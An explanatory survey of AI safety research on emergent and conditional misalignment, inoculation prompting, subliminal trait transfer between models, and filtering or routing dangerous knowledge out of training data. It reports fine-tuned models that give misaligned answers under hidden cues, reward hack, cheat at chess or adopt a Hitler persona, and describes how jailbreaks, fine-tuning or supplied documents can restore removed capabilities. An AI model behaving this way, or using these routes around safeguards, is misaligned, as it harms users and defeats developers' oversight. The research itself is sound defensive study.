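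Dubiński and colleagues found that a model that gives no misaligned answers to standard questions may still misbehave when a question resembles the bad part of its training data. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

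They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Next, the team added a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message, telling it to write its answers inside a snippet of Python. With this prompt, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and only slightly higher, 25.0%, when it made up 90%. The benign data therefore slightly reduced the average rate under this prompt, unlike the clean examples that strengthened Clarke and colleagues' backdoors.

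The cue acts as a trigger that nobody planted, like the banner on the forum's pages. The behaviour it triggers is still broad, because the model gives harmful answers unrelated to fish or code when asked about money or boredom.

In the teaching control, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, as Betley and colleagues had reported. But when Dubiński and colleagues framed the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The stated good purpose had confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to a context rather than prevented it. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

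### Repairing a model with good examples

If a developer discovers the problem after training, further fine-tuning on good data seems to fix it quickly. Wang and colleagues cut a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on only 120 to 140 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it did less to stop the model writing insecure code.

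Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about such fast recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the model appeared to recover after 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of bad data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of training. The team found this turn in the first round but not in later ones, so it is not a dependable warning sign.

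A model that recovers on standard questions may still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. More misalignment remained in a more realistic case. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

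### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Developers can also try to prevent the spread with inoculation prompts, training instructions that explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with a dataset of Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

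To counter emergent misalignment, researchers added a one-sentence system prompt during training, describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar prompt worked against a backdoor when it mentioned that an unusual token would trigger the bad behaviour. The developer did not need to know which token it was or which examples contained it.

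Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the bad examples less surprising. This could reduce learning because, under the loss function, training raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. That factor is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. An instruction that already makes a malicious answer likely therefore leaves little for training to change. In line with this, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. Another prompt, which relied on an invented fact, worked only after the team had taught the model that fact.

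This explanation doesn't fit the evidence perfectly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment in models that had not yet been fine-tuned, perhaps because the models refused. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a prompt can make an answer more likely without making the model produce it.

Inoculation also requires the developer to know which unwanted behaviour to ask for, a limit that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) note in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Their early experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. They also found that an inoculated model cheated more readily when a user asked it to.

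The largest drawback is that the instruction can become a cue for the behaviour, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, and in most training runs the model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt. When they put the inoculation prompt back, it did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. In some runs, a prompt that forbade the behaviour also brought it back. After inoculation against insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one to seek the truth, while the original model did not.

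Inoculation may work better under the conditions in which companies use it. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. In this kind of training, the model learns from its own answers and reasons in writing before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested both conditions with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning and 6.3% when the same answers did not. Neither condition eliminated the misalignment, and learning from its own answers did not clearly help Qwen3-32B.

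A cue can look nothing like the inoculation prompt, so testers cannot rely on wording to find it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared prompts by the internal activity they produced just before the model began its answer. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were misaligned 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how similar the internal activity was to that of the training examples, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning. Testers could use the similarity of internal activity to decide which prompts to try first, if they can see that activity and know which training examples were bad.

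## How traits pass through data that does not mention them

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader can see no sign of it, whereas a reader can see what is wrong with the insecure code or bad medical advice behind emergent misalignment. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025 using lists of numbers, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. Their experiments had no trigger or added clean data, both of which Clarke and colleagues used later.

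### Number lists and owls

The basic experiment starts with two copies of one model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves owls. They have it continue thousands of short lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal, wording the question 50 ways. Students trained on the owl teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026).

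Misalignment can pass the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, had it write number lists, and also removed numbers with negative associations, but the students still became misaligned. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe the transferred misalignment as statistically significant but modest, and as general bad behaviour rather than any specific disposition.

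Cloud and colleagues also looked for a hidden meaning in the lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that language models acting as judges could not identify the trait, and neither could a model that had the lists in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, and so did changing the student's base model. Lists from GPT-4.1 did not pass the owl preference to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026). If the lists contained an obscure reference to owls, another capable model should have been able to learn from it. The signal seems to depend on details that teacher and student share because they started from the same parameters. Later experiments found some transfer of preferences through number lists between different base models, but Feng, Springer and colleagues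 (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe it as weak.

### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why it matters that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. Suppose a teacher acquires a trait through one small training step, and a student with the same starting parameters then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. That step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs are used.

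The reasoning takes a few lines, in a simplified version of the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and L a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes a step of size ε:

θ_T = θ₀ − ε∇L

For an input x, let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter moves slightly. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the original model's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). The student takes a step of size η that reduces half the squared difference:

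θ_S − θ₀ = ηJᵀJ(θ_T − θ₀) = −ηεJᵀJ∇L

The student's trait loss therefore changes by approximately

∇Lᵀ(θ_S − θ₀) = −ηε‖J∇L‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the trait loss falls or stays the same, even if x has nothing to do with the trait. The square appears because the teacher and student start from the same parameters and therefore have the same J. If they started from different parameters, two different matrices would replace J, and the trait loss could rise or fall.

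The theorem assumes that both steps are small enough for these approximations to hold. It also allows the change to be zero. It gives no guarantee for a student that takes thousands of steps, because J and the gradients change as the student trains.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run using small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher network learned to classify digits. The student network was trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

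The student's training gradient was nearly perpendicular to the gradient that would have taught it digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, so the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora subtracted the shared part from those steps, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

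### Tokens and directions

The theorem leaves open which features of a number list carry a preference for owls, and Zur and colleagues proposed that entangled tokens do. A model's output layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so anything that makes "owl" more likely also slightly raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher prompted to prefer owls would write those numbers more often, and training a student on them would make "owl" more likely.

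Schrodi and colleagues tested this by leaving entangled tokens out of the training data, and the preference still passed to the student. They argue that divergence tokens carry the signal. These occur at the few positions in a list where several numbers are about equally likely and the teacher's bias determines which one it writes, whereas at most positions teachers with different favourite animals would write the same number. When the researchers stopped the student from learning at the divergence tokens, most of the effect disappeared.

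This locates the signal in the data but does not explain how a choice between numbers becomes a preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector by taking its average activity under the animal prompt and subtracting its average under a neutral prompt.

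When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the resulting lists passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the prompt was enough to pass it on. Fine-tuning had also given the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the learned behaviour. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best tended to be those whose vector most changed the original model's stated favourite. The vectors for four animals did not change the stated favourite, and none of those four preferences transferred.

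A vector for owls has side effects on number lists. These side effects differ between models, which would explain why the preference for owls rarely passes to a different base model. Adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student share should strengthen the transfer if the side effects are arbitrary, because the noise would create more of them, but weaken it if they come from meaningful associations, such as cats with nine lives. When Hadley and Gultepe added this noise, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

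Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence against a single vector. When they biased teachers with a steering vector, the students acquired that vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without the vector. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may arise because Hadley and Gultepe calculated their vectors from neutral requests for information about each animal, while Blank and colleagues used a prompt to love it. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a vector directly from the prompted teachers' lists.

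The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, because the first concerns the training data and the second the change in the student. Both have good support for simple preferences, but more complicated traits are harder to reduce to one vector.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a new skill could pass from one model to another through unrelated text. They generated a random mathematical function that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples of it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from the text it produced. A student model trained on this text gave answers that explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

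The best steering vector the researchers found matched the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs outside the training range, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%. The student had therefore learned something this vector did not capture.

The skill passed only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but nothing about the function.

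The same team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. Another teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could not win fairly. Its student cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These are demonstrations in selected set-ups, and in each case the student showed the behavior much less often than the teacher.

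### When transfer happens

The training method can determine whether a trait passes. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model prompted to love cats. The students named cats as their favourite animal 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with LoRA at rank 1, the most restricted setting. Penalties that kept the students close to the original model also strengthened the transfer.

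This is surprising, because Soligo and colleagues had used a similar penalty to keep misalignment narrow. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change that fits all the lists, while memorising each list takes a complicated one, so restricting the student favours the preference. Adding more lists has a similar effect, since each new list makes memorising harder. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, but repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect.

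These results correct earlier claims that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA or works only with certain optimisers. The earlier comparison of LoRA ranks used the same learning rate for every student, which was too low for the lowest-rank adapters.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked whether small datasets contain too little information about the trait or whether random sampling hides it. They biased a teacher model with a known steering vector and measured how well a student model recovered it. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists of numbers, while a student trained only on the numbers the teacher had written matched it much less closely, even with tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore held enough information, and most of the extra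 data averaged out the randomness of sampling.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Training data for real models contains far more prose than number lists. In a March 2026 study, Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference could pass through paraphrases, whose meaning is set by the original sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal.

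They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 paraphrases. When the teacher had been prompted to love dolphins, the student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student whose teacher had no such prompt. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point rise for owls could have been due to chance.

Next, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The dolphin teacher's student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the effect for eagles was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by an unprompted teacher produced no significant change, so merely mentioning the animals did not cause the effect. The teacher also does not seem to have softened the insults. A manual check of paraphrases flagged by another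 model found only seven softened or reversed ones for dolphins, 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

Small differences in meaning may remain, since people did not systematically check the paraphrases. This matters because of a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a preference passes through ordinary answers and can cross between model families. Filters had removed every obvious reference to the preference from those answers, but later work found subtle traces that people and language models could often recognise. Some traits that appear to pass subliminally may therefore pass through content that a better filter would catch.

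### Diluting the data and searching for the trait

One possible defence is to mix in examples from a model without the trait. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) compared this with other ways to pass on a teacher's mathematical ability without its animal preference. The two they judged effective were inoculation prompting and training for more passes on fewer unique examples. The success of the second fits Feng and colleagues' results. Mixing in clean data can also backfire. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean number lists turned a weak trait into a backdoor.

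None of these techniques reveals what the trait is. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to discover it from the data. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, that same prompt should make the original model most likely to write the dataset. Their method, SALVE, searches for the prompt s that minimises

average of −log P(reply | request, s)

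SALVE first adjusts a string of numerical vectors that stands in for the prompt, then has the model put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best existing method. In data diluted with unrelated examples, it still named the trait whenever the data changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when a steering vector had biased the teacher. It may also miss traits that no prompt can describe, such as the random function, for which Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that matched the student.

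Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several fine-tuned students instead. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher produce datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. The trait should change the parameters in much the same way every time, while the skills involved vary from task to task. STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

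û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average parameter change and S records how the changes vary between datasets. In effect, it divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose that three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. After the division, the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.5.

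In tests with ten tasks, Egan and colleagues used STIFLE to calculate the direction from nine and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. This suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. Pushing the student far along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which lets an auditor identify the trait. However, STIFLE always produces a direction, even when there is no trait. The team tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, and a trait that appears only on certain tasks would violate its main assumption.

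### Data attribution as a filter

Data attribution does not depend on what an example appears to be about, so in principle it could find harmful examples that look harmless. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three attribution methods on number lists, using three models and three animals per model. The most elaborate method, EK-FAC, approximates the influence formula that Paulo and colleagues applied to openly bad advice. The other two mainly compare gradient directions.

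The researchers trained separate students on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the data. They then divided the difference in the students' animal preference by the full effect of fine-tuning. A result of 1 means the ranking separates the data as strongly as fine-tuning changes the model, and 0 means it does not separate the data at all.

When EK-FAC ranked individual tokens, the result was between 0.25 and 1.30 in every case. When it ranked whole examples, it worked fairly well on Qwen2.5-3B but poorly on Llama-3.2-1B, and on Olmo 3 7B the result was close to zero for every animal except dogs. The simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Whole examples may be harder to rank because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many lists.

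Separating divergence tokens from the rest usually worked better than attribution for individual tokens, but ranking whole examples by their number of divergence tokens did not. Finding divergence tokens also requires versions of the teacher with different biases, which a developer who received the data from elsewhere would not have. Attribution is similarly limited because the developer must specify the behaviour to trace. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked with one animal and failed with another, so a developer could not tell in advance whether to trust it.

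### Training on synthetic data

Developers who train a model on another model's output cannot rely only on reading or filtering that output. They also need to know which model generated it and to test that model for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues recommend. The risk is greatest when the two models share a base model. The Olmo 3 team used GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 to rewrite text for a model with different starting parameters. This difference should block most of the model-specific signal, but not biases visible in the text itself.

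Training a model on the outputs of specialists, as DeepSeek-AI did for V4, carries more risk if the specialists and the final model come from the same base. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a specialist would pass on a trait with much less data if the final model learned from its full probabilities rather than its text. It is not yet clear whether the findings extend to training in which the final model writes the answers and the specialist only scores each token.

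Testing a dataset with a small trial run may also mislead. The same 25,800 lists had almost no effect under full fine-tuning and a very large one with a rank-1 adapter, so a trial is informative only if it uses the method and amount of data planned for the final model. Even then, direct questions can fail to reveal a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when asked to tell a story.

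## Removing dangerous knowledge by filtering training data

Dangerous knowledge is usually easier to filter out than traits that leave no visible sign in the data, because a model learns about pathogens or explosives mostly from text that is openly about them. A developer can remove that text before training so that the model never learns the subject.

More often, developers leave dangerous knowledge in the training data and then use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters. Users can extract it with cleverly worded prompts, called jailbreaks, and anyone able to fine-tune the model can train the refusals away. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add programs that screen requests and answers, but people who download an open-weight model can leave those programs out, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

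Unlearning tries to erase a subject from a finished model, but the effects have not lasted well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid earlier unlearning techniques. The paper tested whether a model would stay ignorant for longer if it had never seen the material.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter out biology related to biological weapons. They measured models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for hazardous ones.

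The first stage of the filter searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. It kept every document with fewer than two of those terms, which was 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The rest could go to the second stage, a classifier made by fine-tuning a small language model on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The classifier therefore processed less than a tenth of the data, which took 0.83% of the compute used for training.

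The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier to keep some of the flagged midtraining documents, so it removed only 4.96% of all midtraining documents.

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, about four times the compute-optimal amount. For the models trained on filtered data, the team used a small part of the remaining text twice to reach the same total.

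A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology. However, the unfiltered model's own knowledge was limited, because the team had trained it only until it got half of the original questions right.

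Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of what the model knew beyond guessing. The unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance to begin with, which makes this weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

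A classifier's accuracy on test documents may be a poor guide to how its filter affects a model. Chen and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless documents, then tested how well different classifiers told them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it cost too much to run on a whole pretraining dataset. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The team then combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the generated documents.

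### Bringing the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect of filtering would last by fine-tuning their models on the documents used to build the keyword list. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models any knowledge of the target subject.

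O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, so for some subjects the data and the expertise to collect it may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

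When the filtered data is public, others can use it to restore what a model didn't learn. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed this gap at every size, for less than $80 even with the largest model. Restoring larger models costs more, so the price might become a real obstacle for much bigger ones, but nobody has shown this.

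An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

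Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts. It worked well alongside filtering, but every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is true of a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when an agent can search for papers on its own, combine dozens of them and turn them into a plan.

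### Filtering single tokens

Dangerous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents, but a document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on compute-optimal amounts of educational web text.

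Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, since a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford picked out 600 features that respond to medical text from a sparse autoencoder built for one of Google's models. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already counted as medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Labelling the entire collection this way would have taken too much compute, so they used a sample of the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters, which needs less.

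They then compared two ways of filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but takes them out of the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ mᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens; θ)

Here mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model isn't trained to predict medical tokens, but they stay in its input as context for later tokens, so it may still learn something about them. The other method, removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. The model is then never exposed to the tokens labelled as medical, but its training sentences have gaps.

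Rathi and Radford express the damage from filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

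Both figures grew with model size, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the loss on medical text falls with compute C as C^(−b) without filtering and as C^(−b′) with it, where b′ is smaller because there is less medical text to learn from. The filtered model matches an unfiltered one trained with compute C₀ when C₀^(−b) = C^(−b′). The slowdown is then

C/C₀ = C^(1 − b′/b)

and it rises with C. Both models improve with scale, but the unfiltered one improves faster.

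The slowdown ratio is much larger than the corresponding difference in loss. If the exponent b were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to depend on extrapolation, because an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the main series. Under compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest.

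The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. When models answered ordinary health questions in their own words, a judge model rated the token-filtered model's answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores outside biology and medicine stayed about the same, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

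### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognising it, and so bad at refusing to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

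Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish words it has practised from words it has not. Consistent with this, the filtered models could separate medical text from other text but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore get such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse only some questions within it.

Token removal also lasted longer under retraining. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a leading unlearning method, by counting how many medical tokens each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, while the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the two teams used different subjects and model sizes and compared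 filtering with different safeguards.

### Routing knowledge into removable parts

All these filters depend on labels, and labels contain mistakes. When Rathi and Radford flipped even a small share of their labels at random, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Large models can still learn the permitted subjects from the remaining data, but the extra filtering lowers performance overall.

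In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worry that the dangerous documents a filter misses will matter more as models grow. They cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor barely depends on the size of the training set. The comparison is loose, because a body of scientific knowledge is much harder to learn than a response to one phrase. But larger models generally learn more from each example.

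Shilov and colleagues' alternative builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). The model trains on the dangerous text, but the training procedure steers what the model learns from that text into a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues' version treats each passage according to its label.

| Label | Removable parameters while the model reads the passage | Parameters that the gradient step changes |
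|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Active | Removable ones only |
| Safe | Set to zero | All the others |
| Uncertain | Active | All |

From passages labelled safe, the rest of the network learns to work without the removable part. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because the removable part of the model soon specialises in the dangerous subject. Unlabelled passages on that subject then mostly change the parameters that already handle it. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Smaller models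 retained more Spanish.

They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Routing struck a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did, but it slowed training by about 5 to 6%. Retraining restored the biology in 350 steps after either routing or strict filtering, and in 50 steps after RMU.

The method's main attraction is that one training run produces two models, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects, each with its own module that a developer can switch on for trusted users. The company AE Studio and its collaborators tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that one such model behaved much like several separately filtered ones. Anthropic, which took part in the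 work, has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Dangerous text updates only designated experts, which the developer can remove.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, far larger than any in these experiments. The Decoder reported that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had helped government testers with offensive hacking without objecting. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to release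 weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

Moonshot's internal test measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and Moonshot said the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, as The Indian Express reported.

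One reason may be that hacking is mostly a skill rather than a set of facts. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, run tools and correct its own mistakes. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be better at programming. In contrast, a medical exam requires facts that a model can hardly work out from the rest of its training data.

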